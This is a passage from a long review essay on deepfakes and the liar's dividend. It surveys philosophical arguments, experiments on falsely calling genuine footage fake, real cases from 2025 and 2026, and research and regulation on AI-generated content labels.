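Rini presents her argument as a warning about the future, and its most important claim is hard to test. She suspects that people lie less about public events than they did before recording was widespread, but she offers no measurements. To learn whether deepfakes are undoing that effect, researchers would need to know how often people lied about events that somebody might have filmed, before and after deepfakes became common.

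### The case against collapse

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that Rini misdescribes why we trust recordings. In his view, people who believe a video have always relied both on their own eyes and on the many people who make, edit and publish recordings and who mostly follow shared rules. He compares this to reading a thermometer. You can believe the temperature without trusting any particular person, but you depend on manufacturers and others to keep thermometers accurate.

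If Habgood-Coote is right, a deceptive deepfake breaks the rules of a practice, as some people have always done. That makes videos less reliable, as Fallis says, but it doesn't turn them into a different kind of evidence, as Rini fears. Habgood-Coote also questions whether honest reporting depends so heavily on recordings. We can check witnesses against one another, and a recording would still help with that if we treated it as one more witness's account.

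Much of his evidence is historical. In 1869, after a man sold portraits that appeared to show ghosts beside the sitters, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 a French portrait photographer, Eugène Appert, sold invented scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune. He photographed actors and pasted the heads of real Communards onto the actors' bodies. American newspapers printed altered and staged pictures for decades, and one photographer defended the practice in a speech to his professional association in 1902.

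Newspapers stopped faking pictures because journalists' professional standards changed, not because someone invented a detector. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote describes how journalists built a professional identity around reporting facts, and how "fake" changed from a neutral name for a technique into an insult that news photographers then used against colleagues who altered their pictures. The philosopher Dominic Lopes similarly argues that people kept trusting news photographs after digital editing became easy because the profession punishes manipulation.

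This history is a good reason to doubt predictions of collapse, and *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* points out that the catastrophe that seemed imminent in 2018 has not happened. But the history also shows that recovery can be slow, since altered news pictures were common from the 1880s into the 1920s. The rules that restored trust applied to professionals who had jobs and reputations to lose, and they do little to constrain people who post anonymously.

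Another part of Habgood-Coote's case is now out of date. In 2023 he pointed out that most deepfakes were unconvincing and that good ones took skill and considerable computing power. Listeners can now barely detect cloned voices, and a first-year student has produced homemade political deepfakes. His argument about shared rules doesn't depend on fakes being bad, but the rules now have to protect against fakes that are more convincing and easier to make.

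### Does trust move to known sources?

Rini and Habgood-Coote both give viewers a reason to pay more attention to who is behind a recording. If a video is only as reliable as its maker's reputation, or as the rules its maker follows, then someone who doubts the footage of the laugh should ask who published it. Suspicion would then hurt anonymous clips most and might even help trusted broadcasters. Vaccari and Chadwick asked only about news on social media, so their results don't rule this out. A person who trusts that news less may trust a newspaper more.

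To test this idea, researchers could show people the same genuine clip from either a known broadcaster or an unknown account, with or without a generic warning. If trust moves to known sources, the warning should widen the gap in belief between the two versions. None of these experiments made this comparison.

Spearing and colleagues came closest when they introduced the synthetic witness to the hit-and-run as either a respected doctor or a convicted fraudster. People thought the doctor's video gave more reliable information. The warning reduced perceived reliability more for the doctor's video than for the fraudster's, which narrowed the gap. But this was a specific warning about a fake, not a generic one, and the witness was the speaker in the video, not its publisher.

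Viewers may not start judging footage by its source unprompted, since displaying sources more prominently did not help people spot manipulated images. Those who do look for the source's name also have to check that it is genuine, because anyone who can fake footage of a politician can add a broadcaster's logo to it.

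## Why calling real evidence fake can work

Even if the journalist's recording of the laugh is genuine, the politician can tell voters that AI made it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by claiming that genuine evidence is fake. In a 2019 article quoted in The Star's *Fake news?* (2025), they warned that a sceptical public would be "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence".

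Voters who saw the laugh still remember it after the politician calls the clip fake. He is trying to change the source they assign to it, from a camera in the room to an AI generator. He may not need to convince them, because general distrust of footage already makes both sources seem possible, and a voter who can't decide between them may not hold the laugh against him.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, distinguish two ways to call real evidence fake. One is to raise uncertainty about evidence in general. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012, and advised patience. The other is to rally supporters against an enemy. Experts had confirmed that recordings of the American mayor Jim Fouts insulting women and Black people were authentic, but he called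 them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King Day.

Raising uncertainty should work by making people doubt the source. Rallying can also work on people who don't doubt the source, because it gives them a reason to stay loyal.

### How far a denial should move a viewer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people always deny a fake and deny a genuine clip half the time. A viewer is 90% sure that the clip of the laugh is genuine. Out of 100 such clips, 90 would be genuine and 10 would be fake. The people in them would deny 45 of the genuine clips and all 10 fakes. So 45 of the 55 denied clips would be genuine, and a denial should lower the viewer's confidence from 90% to 82%. A viewer who started at 60% should drop to 43%.

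In general, if g is the probability that the clip is genuine and q is the chance that someone denies a genuine clip, then:

P(genuine | denied) = qg / (qg + 1 − g)

| Sure the clip is genuine before the denial | After it, if people deny half of genuine clips | If they deny 90% | If they deny all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| 60% | 43% | 57% | 60% |
| 30% | 18% | 28% | 30% |

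The same denial lowers one viewer's belief in the clip by 8 points and another's by 17, and the second viewer now thinks the clip is more likely fake than genuine. A denial therefore helps a guilty politician more when viewers already had doubts. But if everyone always denies, a denial carries no information, and viewers should keep their earlier beliefs. An innocent politician's truthful denial of a deepfake would then not help either.

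Voters may also disagree about q, the probability that the politician would deny a genuine clip. After a denial, a supporter who puts q at 10% should lower her confidence that the clip is genuine from 90% to 47%. An opponent who thinks he would deny anything should stay at 90%. Both are updating correctly given their assumptions about his honesty.

### Five experiments with American voters

Schiff and colleagues tested the tactic in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In two experiments, some participants watched a clip of the remark and others read a transcript. In four, some participants then saw no response from the politician and others saw an invented rebuttal.

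The uncertainty rebuttal said that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The rallying one, which Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, paraphrases, said that opponents would say anything to hurt the politician, but supporters knew who was on their side. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the gain in support over no response, in standard deviations:

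| Experiment | Evidence | Uncertainty rebuttal | Rallying rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | Not significant | Not significant |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | Not significant | 0.14 |
| Four experiments combined | Text | 0.17 | 0.21 |

These gains are modest, but a politician gets them from a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the transcript without a rebuttal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a rebuttal.

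Only one of the four comparisons with video showed a gain. It came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been high. More people had also heard of deepfakes by then (92%, up from 78%), and the participants came from a different survey platform, so Schiff and colleagues could not say why the result had changed. The comparison of text with video is also flawed, because the politician alleged that someone had made a deepfake when the evidence was a video, but said only that the story was false and misleading when it was text. People may find it harder to believe that someone forged evidence than that a report was wrong, whether the evidence is video or text.

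If the rebuttals worked by making people doubt the source, belief in the scandal should have fallen. In three experiments it did not change significantly. The researchers suspected that their question was unclear, because "the story about the politician" might mean either the scandal or his reply to it. In the last experiment they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of people who saw no rebuttal, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% of those who saw the uncertainty rebuttal and 35% of those who saw the rallying one. This is some evidence that the rebuttals changed what people thought had happened, but it comes from one experiment with a better question, and only for text.

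Another experiment compared the uncertainty rebuttal with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The rebuttal produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference could easily be due to chance. Claiming misinformation may therefore add little to plain denial, which politicians could always use. Schiff and colleagues raise another possibility, that plain denials also work better now than they used to.

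A fact-check seemed to remove the benefit of claiming misinformation, but there was little benefit to remove. In the second experiment, participants who read a statement rejecting the politician's claim supported him about as much as if he had said nothing. Without the fact-check, his claim had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that comparison, which was on the border of significance. These experiments therefore don't show that a fact-check would remove a large benefit.

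### A deepfake claim against an apology

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that video resists false claims, because some clips in earlier studies were already familiar to participants, and familiarity may have made them seem truer. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of an American state politician slurring and pausing during a speech. Participants imagined finding it on social media with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an invented apology or an invented claim that the video was a deepfake.

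| Politician in the video | Response | Leadership ability (1 to 7) | Video is manipulated (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Republican | Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Texas Republican | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Connecticut Democrat | Deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Connecticut Democrat | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The false claim raised both ratings for both politicians. On the manipulation scale, where 4 meant "undecided", the claim left viewers of the Democrat unsure and viewers of the Republican leaning towards "manipulated". People who read the Republican's apology were, on average, undecided about whether the video was manipulated, even though he had just admitted it was real.

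Source monitoring accounts for only a small part of the difference in leadership ratings. Ratings were 1.22 points higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 points of this, about a sixth, came from people believing that the video was manipulated. That share is uncertain because a single question is a crude measure of belief, and because people who thought well of a politician may have been more willing to call the video fake.

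The apology may explain much of the remaining difference. A viewer who sees a slurred speech can put it down to tiredness or illness, but an apology confirms the worst explanation. No one in the experiment saw the video without a response, so the results can't show whether the deepfake claim raised ratings or the apology lowered them. If a politician who stayed silent would also have scored about 4, the false deepfake claim didn't help him and the apology lowered his rating by a point.

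This also helps reconcile the two sets of results. Schiff and colleagues compared calling a video fake with staying silent, and mostly found no gain. Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologizing and found a difference of about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff's American team found with text. Being drunk at work may also be more damaging to admit than an offensive remark, because it bears directly on whether someone can lead. And the German experiment took place more than a year after the last American one, when people had heard more about deepfakes. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

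### What happened to three real claims

On 2 September 2025, reporters asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a black bag out of an upper window of the White House. He said it was "probably AI-generated" and that the windows don't open. Hours earlier, a White House official had said that a contractor was doing regular maintenance (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*).

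Trump called a video of a bag being thrown out of the White House fake, although his own staff had already undercut that claim. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid told ABC News that he saw no evidence of AI (Inal, Looft and colleagues, 2025, *Trump calls video of bag thrown out of White House fake*). The shadows were consistent, the flags moved naturally, and the video ran longer than the eight to ten seconds that generators typically managed at the time. Little was at stake, but Trump told reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

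On the same day, American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people, and Trump posted footage of the strike. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said AI had very likely made the footage, and described "almost cartoonish animation". Reuters ran the video through a detection tool and found no evidence of manipulation, according to a Reuters report archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported that relatives shared names and photographs of the dead.

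The Venezuelan government changed its account of the strike. Atlas News (2025) reported that the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, condemned it as an "illegal massacre" on 3 September. A day later he called it "fake news", and the following week he confirmed that the boat and the deaths were real, as Latin Times (2025) reported. By then he was disputing who the victims were, saying that none belonged to the gang Trump had named. The claim of fakery had become a problem because the government could hardly accuse the United States of killing 11 people while also claiming that the strike never happened.

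In the third case, members of the public called real evidence fake. Border Patrol officers shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. Videos then emerged of a confrontation 11 days before his death, in which he kicked out the tail light of a federal vehicle and agents forced him to the ground (Biesecker and Bedayn, 2026). Webworm's *Not AI. Very Real* describes people online dismissing the footage as AI. Snopes found that the footage was real, and Pretti's family and their lawyer confirmed this. The family had no obvious reason to vouch for footage that showed him in a bad light, which makes their word more convincing.

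People can doubt real evidence without a politician prompting them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which examines Sudan, treats this as a separate problem, in which audiences reject truthful material because they perceive it as a deepfake. Their doubt may still benefit someone, even if nobody lied.

None of these claims lasted long in the press, but that doesn't mean the tactic usually fails. These cases are well documented because other evidence settled them. If a claim had succeeded, people would still be arguing about whether the footage was real. The reports also don't show how many people believed the claims, or kept believing them after the facts came out.

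### Doubt about the source, or loyalty?

The weaker results with video roughly match what source monitoring would predict. Viewers see and hear the politician make the remark, while readers have only a report of it, and most people in 2021 still had reason to think a face and voice were hard to fake. Belief fell in the last American experiment and perceived manipulation rose in the German one, which also suggests that falsely calling evidence fake can change the source people assign to it.

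Partisanship explains only part of the effect. In the American experiments, the rallying rebuttal raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party. The Germans who judged the slurred speeches couldn't vote for either politician, and most didn't know who the politicians were.

Party loyalty has a clearer effect on which genuine videos people reject in the first place. In an experiment by Barari and colleagues, people often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake when it showed a leading figure from their own party in a scandal. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, partisans disagreed more about which authentic videos were real than about which deepfakes were fake.

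This could be ordinary source guessing. A Democrat who thinks a Democratic leader would never say such a thing will find the footage implausible and guess that it is fake, even without any wish to protect the leader. But people might also want the video to be fake, or call it fake in a survey to show which side they are on.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people how likely the politician is to do such a thing, then paying some of them for correct answers about the video. If prior expectations account for the gap between the parties, partisans are guessing based on what seems plausible. If the gap is smaller among people who are paid, some of the unpaid partisans gave answers they knew were wrong.

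In experiments where belief in the scandal apparently did not fall, support for the politician still rose, including among his opponents. Neither doubt about the source nor loyalty explains this. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a combative reply may make a politician look strong, or show voters that he shares their dislike of the mainstream media. Such a reply would help him whether voters saw footage of the scandal or heard a rumour about it, so its effect has little to do with AI.

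Source-monitoring research also predicts that the effect of falsely calling a genuine clip fake will change over time. Neither team tested this, because both questioned people in the same session. People can forget the false claim, just as they can forget a label saying "fake", and those who do should go back to judging the clip by its plausibility. A politician with a reputation for callousness would then lose most of the claim's benefit within weeks, while a well-liked one would keep more of it. People can also forget a fact-check, so some voters may later remember that the clip was disputed but not how the dispute ended.

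### Will better fakes make the lie pay more?

Better fakes should at first make false denials more effective. In the worked example, a denial lowered confidence that the clip was real by 8 percentage points for a viewer who was 90% sure and by 17 for one who was 60% sure. Politicians have had little room to deny video evidence because people think video is hard to fake, but that belief is weakening. Schiff and colleagues suggest in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that false claims about video may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. The effect depends on how common and how good people think fakes are, so alarming news could make false denials more effective even in a year when fakes did not improve.

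Each denial should count for less, however, if more guilty politicians deny genuine footage. With q at 90%, the belief of the viewer who started at 60% falls by only 3 points. Grohmann and colleagues leave open whether claims also lose their effect when they are repeated. They should for a politician who gets caught, but only if voters remember that his earlier claims were false. People who recall that a previous scandal involved "something about a deepfake", but forget that the video was real, may even find his next denial more plausible.

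A denial also has less effect on viewers who already doubt the clip, because they have less belief to lose. In the example, the drop is largest, at about 17 percentage points, when the viewer starts out nearly 60% sure that the clip is genuine, and it shrinks as the starting belief falls. A viewer who starts at 30% drops by 12 points.

When most viewers doubt a genuine clip before the politician responds, he escapes blame more easily. But an experiment comparing his denial with silence would find a smaller benefit from lying, because the doubt helps him even if he says nothing. To track this, researchers should repeat the same test every few years and report both how much genuine footage harms a politician who stays silent and how much he gains by lying.

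The effect should also depend on what other evidence there is. Better generators don't make testimony from a White House official, a victim's relatives or a dead man's family less credible, and in the cases from 2025 and 2026 such people helped to defeat the claim that real evidence was fake. A politician who laughs in front of two other journalists would face the same difficulty. The liar's dividend should grow most where a single recording is the only evidence, as with leaked audio of a private conversation, unless signed records of how it was captured can authenticate it. Listeners can already barely tell cloned voices from real ones, and the only other witnesses may have their own reasons to lie. Neither team has yet tested a false claim against audio alone.

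## Labels that mark content as AI-generated

An AI label is a visible notice that someone made or altered an item with AI. A label on a fabricated clip of the laugh would warn voters not to treat it as real footage. And if platforms labelled nearly every synthetic clip, the politician would struggle to dismiss a genuine, unlabelled recording as fake. But people tend to forget where a clip came from sooner than they forget what it showed.

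### Four steps between a label and a belief

A label can change what a viewer believes about a clip a month later only if the viewer notices the label, stores it in memory with the clip, recalls it when judging what happened, and changes that judgement because of it.

Suppose 80% of viewers notice the label, 70% of those store it with the clip, 70% of those recall it at the right moment, and 50% of those change their judgement. The share of viewers for whom the label works is:

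.8 × .7 × .7 × .5 = .196

So the label fails for about 80% of viewers, although no single step fails more than half the time. Viewers who judge the clip while the label is still on the screen don't have to store or recall it, so the label works for .8 × .5, or 40%, of them. With these invented rates, an experiment that asked for judgements straight away would find an effect twice as large as the one that lasts.

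All of this assumes that the clip has a label. If only a third of synthetic clips do, the lasting figure falls from about 20% to less than 7%.

### What the law requires and what platforms label

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, which platforms can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose this, but the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover many social media users. The Act also defines deepfakes more broadly than usual, to include realistic fakes of places, objects and events.

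A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to elections, public security and other public interests. The law lists prominent labels on realistic synthetic media as one way to do this, but does not make them compulsory.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and hidden metadata on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*). They also set penalties for removing labels and for labelling human-made content as AI. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, but only to offer users the option of a visible one (LeeYouk, 2026, *Unspectacular Feed*).

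To see how often labels appear in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from four platforms in late August 2026 and examined 500 by hand, 400 of which came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400, using the EU's broad definition, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could be from about 20% to 47%. It may also be lower than 33% because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication and probably missed the best fakes.

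In September they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools. Although 15 of the files had detectable machine-readable marks, the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The last column below shows how many of the labels in the larger collection of posts were visible without opening the post's description.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
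| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

Instagram labelled the most uploads but hid the most labels, and viewers cannot notice a label they never open.

Labelling seems to have improved. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 58% of the AI content in its first TikTok sample and 41% in its second had no label. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI posts were labelled. The audit found only one label that a platform had applied, whereas by 2026 creators had applied only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram labelled 14% of AI uploads in an earlier 2026 test cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, and 82% in a September test, but the two tests used different files.

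Platforms also remove synthetic posts or show them to fewer people. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) examines about 153 million moderation decisions that platforms reported to an EU database under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing or demoting posts more often than labelling them. The database omits any labels that platforms applied without reporting them.

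### Noticing a label and remembering it

A label in plain view can still have little effect on what people remember. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 people in the United Kingdom read a real news article about protests in California. Some saw the original photograph and others saw a closely matched AI image, and each image appeared either with or without a line of text underneath. The line under the AI image said it was created with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and the line under the photograph credited the photographer. Readers spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page, decided whether to sign up for a newsletter, and then said whether the image was AI-generated.

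| Image | Text underneath | Said the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | None | 47.2% |
| Photograph | Photographer's credit | 42.9% |
| AI image | None | 45.8% |
| AI image | AI label | 51.6% |

The label raised the share of correct answers about the AI image by less than six percentage points. If people who had missed or forgotten the label guessed "AI" as often as those who never had one, only about 11% of readers used it. The photographer's credit seems to have made readers slightly less suspicious, and any line under a picture might do the same. Allowing for this effect would raise the estimate to about 17%. Under the hypothetical rates above, 39% of readers would notice, store and recall a label, so those rates may be too high for a small caption.

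People are more likely to notice a label when there is little else to look at. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at faces, some labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". The labels produced an early brain response, and incorrect labels produced a later response that researchers associate with re-evaluating an image. People looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances, but not for longer overall. A label may therefore take some attention from the picture, and a busy feed would take attention from both.

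All the label trials described here measured effects within a single session, so participants had little time to forget the labels. Grubbs (2025), in *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images on subjective feelings of truth*, examined both belief and memory in three experiments, but tested memory for the statements shown beside labelled images (item memory), not for the labels. The week-long follow-up by Guo and colleagues tested memory for corrections to false headlines, and those corrections are more explicit than an AI label.

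The best available guide to whether people will remember AI labels is research on memory for other source information. People remembered most of the badges they tried to memorise, but not which trivia came from AI-authored sites. Memory for labels in a feed is probably closer to memory for where the trivia came from. A useful trial would show people labelled clips and ask them a month later whether they had seen each clip, whether it had a label, and whether the event happened. Comparing the answers would show whether a label failed because people forgot it or because they remembered it and believed the clip anyway.

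### How much a label changes belief

In a late 2023 experiment reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Some posts had a process label describing how the image was made, some had a harm label warning that it may mislead, and some had a label that did both. Participants completed an unrelated task before rating how much they believed the post's claim, so they had to remember the label at least briefly.

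Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with AI images and half with genuine news photographs. They asked whether the event in each picture had really taken place. The table gives the effect of each label compared with no label, in standard deviations:

| Trial | Label | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg, October 2023 | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| Wittenberg, October 2023 | Manipulated | −0.27 |
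| Wittenberg, October 2023 | False | −0.23 |
| Wittenberg, December 2023 | AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 |
| Wittenberg, December 2023 | Altered and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Pawelczyk, April 2025 | AI-generated | −0.27 |
| Pawelczyk, April 2025 | Misleading | −0.28 |

These effects are modest. A fall of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 39th.

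In the October experiment, "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-generated" did, though the difference was only just significant. The German trial found no difference between its two labels, but its "Misleading" label also stated that AI had generated the media, so the two were more alike than their names suggest. Across the labels in the December experiment, the credibility of the image fell more than belief in the claim (0.34 compared with 0.25), which makes sense because a false picture can accompany a true claim. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post.

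Who applies the label seems to matter less. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested 1,018 people in the Netherlands with notices attributed to an AI system, fact-checkers or other users. Each notice labelled the picture AI-generated and the post misleading. The effects of the three types of notice did not differ significantly overall, though notices from other users worked best for posts about immigration.

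People can also believe a label and still be persuaded by the message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points, and labelling them as AI-generated made no difference. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed the labels.

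Being persuaded by an argument labelled as AI-generated need not be a mistake, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. But a clip of a politician laughing is evidence that the politician laughed only if it is a real recording. Yet about half the people who accepted that John Carter's confession was a deepfake still used it to judge him guilty, so it may be reasonable to guess that a remembered label changes a judgement about half the time.

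### When the labelled claim is true

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so their labels could have improved people's judgement or just made them more sceptical. To tell which, researchers also have to label true claims.

In 2024, Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. People seemed to assume that AI had written the whole story without human supervision.

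The effect also appears in a sample chosen to represent the public. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but it did not change their support for it or raise general concern about misinformation. The effect on accuracy was smaller among people who had just read an explanation of generative AI, perhaps because the notice surprised them less.

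*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with pictures that separated scepticism from better judgement more clearly. In it, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 posts. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts.

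Among people who saw labels, correct rejections of false claims with AI images rose from 82.1% to 84.9%, but they also wrongly rejected more true claims with AI images. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by d′, was slightly lower than in the group without labels (0.41 compared with 0.47). The labels mostly made people demand more evidence before believing claims with AI images, even though an image's origin was unrelated to whether the claim was true in this experiment.

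Outside the experiment, an AI label may often be a clue that a post's claim is false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts that used AI images to illustrate true claims, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. If most AI images attached to news claims illustrate falsehoods, it is reasonable to doubt a labelled post. That doubt will become less reasonable if news organisations start using AI illustrations routinely.

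Results from other trials differ on how much labels affect belief in the claim. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study of 11,044 people, labels lowered belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about where the images came from but not about whether they were true.

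On science posts, AI labels may make it harder for readers to tell correct information from misinformation. In a 2026 experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct information seem less credible. The Debrief reports that it also made misinformation seem more credible. Some readers may see AI as an impartial authority on science, but that would not explain why the label lowered credibility only for correct posts.

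### What a missing label implies

Viewers can also learn something from the absence of a label. If s is the share of items that are synthetic, c is the share of synthetic items that have labels, and no genuine item has one, then:

P(synthetic | no label) = s(1 − c) / (1 − sc)

If 30% of items are synthetic, the results are:

| Synthetic items labelled | Unlabelled fakes per 1,000 items | Chance that an unlabelled item is synthetic |
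|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | .30 |
| 30% | 210 | .23 |
| 61% | 117 | .14 |
| 95% | 15 | .02 |

A missing label is only weak evidence that an item is genuine when 30% of AI-generated content is labeled, but good evidence when 95% is. At 95%, however, the few fakes that escape labeling will be more convincing.

The calculation assumes that platforms are equally likely to miss any synthetic item, but people who want to deceive can remove the machine-readable marks or use a tool that doesn't add them. Suppose 30 of the 300 synthetic items are meant to deceive, and platforms label 90% of the harmless ones but only 30% of the deceptive ones. Then 48 synthetic items go unlabelled, and 21 of them are deceptive. Only 6% of unlabelled items are synthetic, but 44% of those are deceptive, compared with 10% of all synthetic items. The audit suggests that something like this happens, because platforms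 labelled AI posts found through searches for political or crisis terms less often than those found through searches for AI terms.

Researchers first studied this kind of inference with fact-checks. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unlabelled ones slightly more, which they called the implied truth effect. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, this increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings. Adding "verified" labels to checked headlines removed the increase.

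An AI label could similarly affect whether people think unlabelled pictures are authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling only three of the six AI images that each person in the two label groups saw. Authenticity ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 on a 0-to-1 scale (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the direct effect of a label.

The rise was much smaller than the missing labels justified. Three of the nine unlabelled pictures were synthetic, so someone who knew how the labels worked should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was genuine from 50% to 67%. Participants did not know this, and the small rise suggests that they inferred little from missing labels. The rise was significant for genuine photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011). If that difference is real, partial labelling mainly helped people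 trust authentic pictures, but the trial was too small to confirm the difference.

The trial with 11,044 people also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this. The effect is probably real but small.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people can draw a more harmful inference from a missing label. People who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made photographs. LeeYouk cites this finding in *Unspectacular Feed* as a reason for caution about labels. In the group with accurate labels, a missing label correctly implied that the photograph was human-made, but not that its caption was true. Someone could caption a real photograph of the politician laughing at a wedding as his response to the hospital closure, and the labels on other people's AI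 pictures could make that caption easier to believe.

### Designing a label that lasts

The simplest way to help people notice a label is to put it on the picture instead of in the description. This should also help them remember the label along with the picture, because they see it as part of the scene. The label also stays in screenshots and copies unless someone crops or edits it out. These trials did not compare memory for labels inside a picture with memory for labels underneath, so the memory benefit is still a prediction.

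The marks people currently use are too inconspicuous to test it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a mark or text about AI inside 31 of 141 posts that AI or other 3D software had generated. In 14 of the 31, the only mark was a small Gemini symbol in the bottom-right corner, which few viewers would recognise and anyone could crop out. Most of the 31 already had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption.

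LeeYouk built a more conspicuous alternative, a prototype feed that can cover the AI-generated parts of a picture with a blur and an explanation until the viewer chooses to look. The 15 viewers who tried it used the explanations when judging posts, but a creator's openness about using AI didn't always make them trust what the picture showed. Creators also have reasons to avoid such a prominent notice. One creator LeeYouk interviewed worried that people would see an AI label, assume AI had made the whole post, and scroll past it.

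Recall is the hardest step to improve, because a platform cannot show a label when people discuss a clip offline. It can show the label again whenever the clip reappears, which gives viewers who have forgotten it another chance to notice it. EU election guidelines recommend that labels stay with content when users reshare it.

The label should also appear as early as possible. Research on the sleeper effect suggests that disbelief is more likely to fade when people learn the reason to doubt a message after they have received it. A label that a platform adds three days later may do little for people who have already watched the clip, even if they eventually see the label. The notice in the British trial came at the end of the article, which would be a poor position if the aim were lasting doubt.

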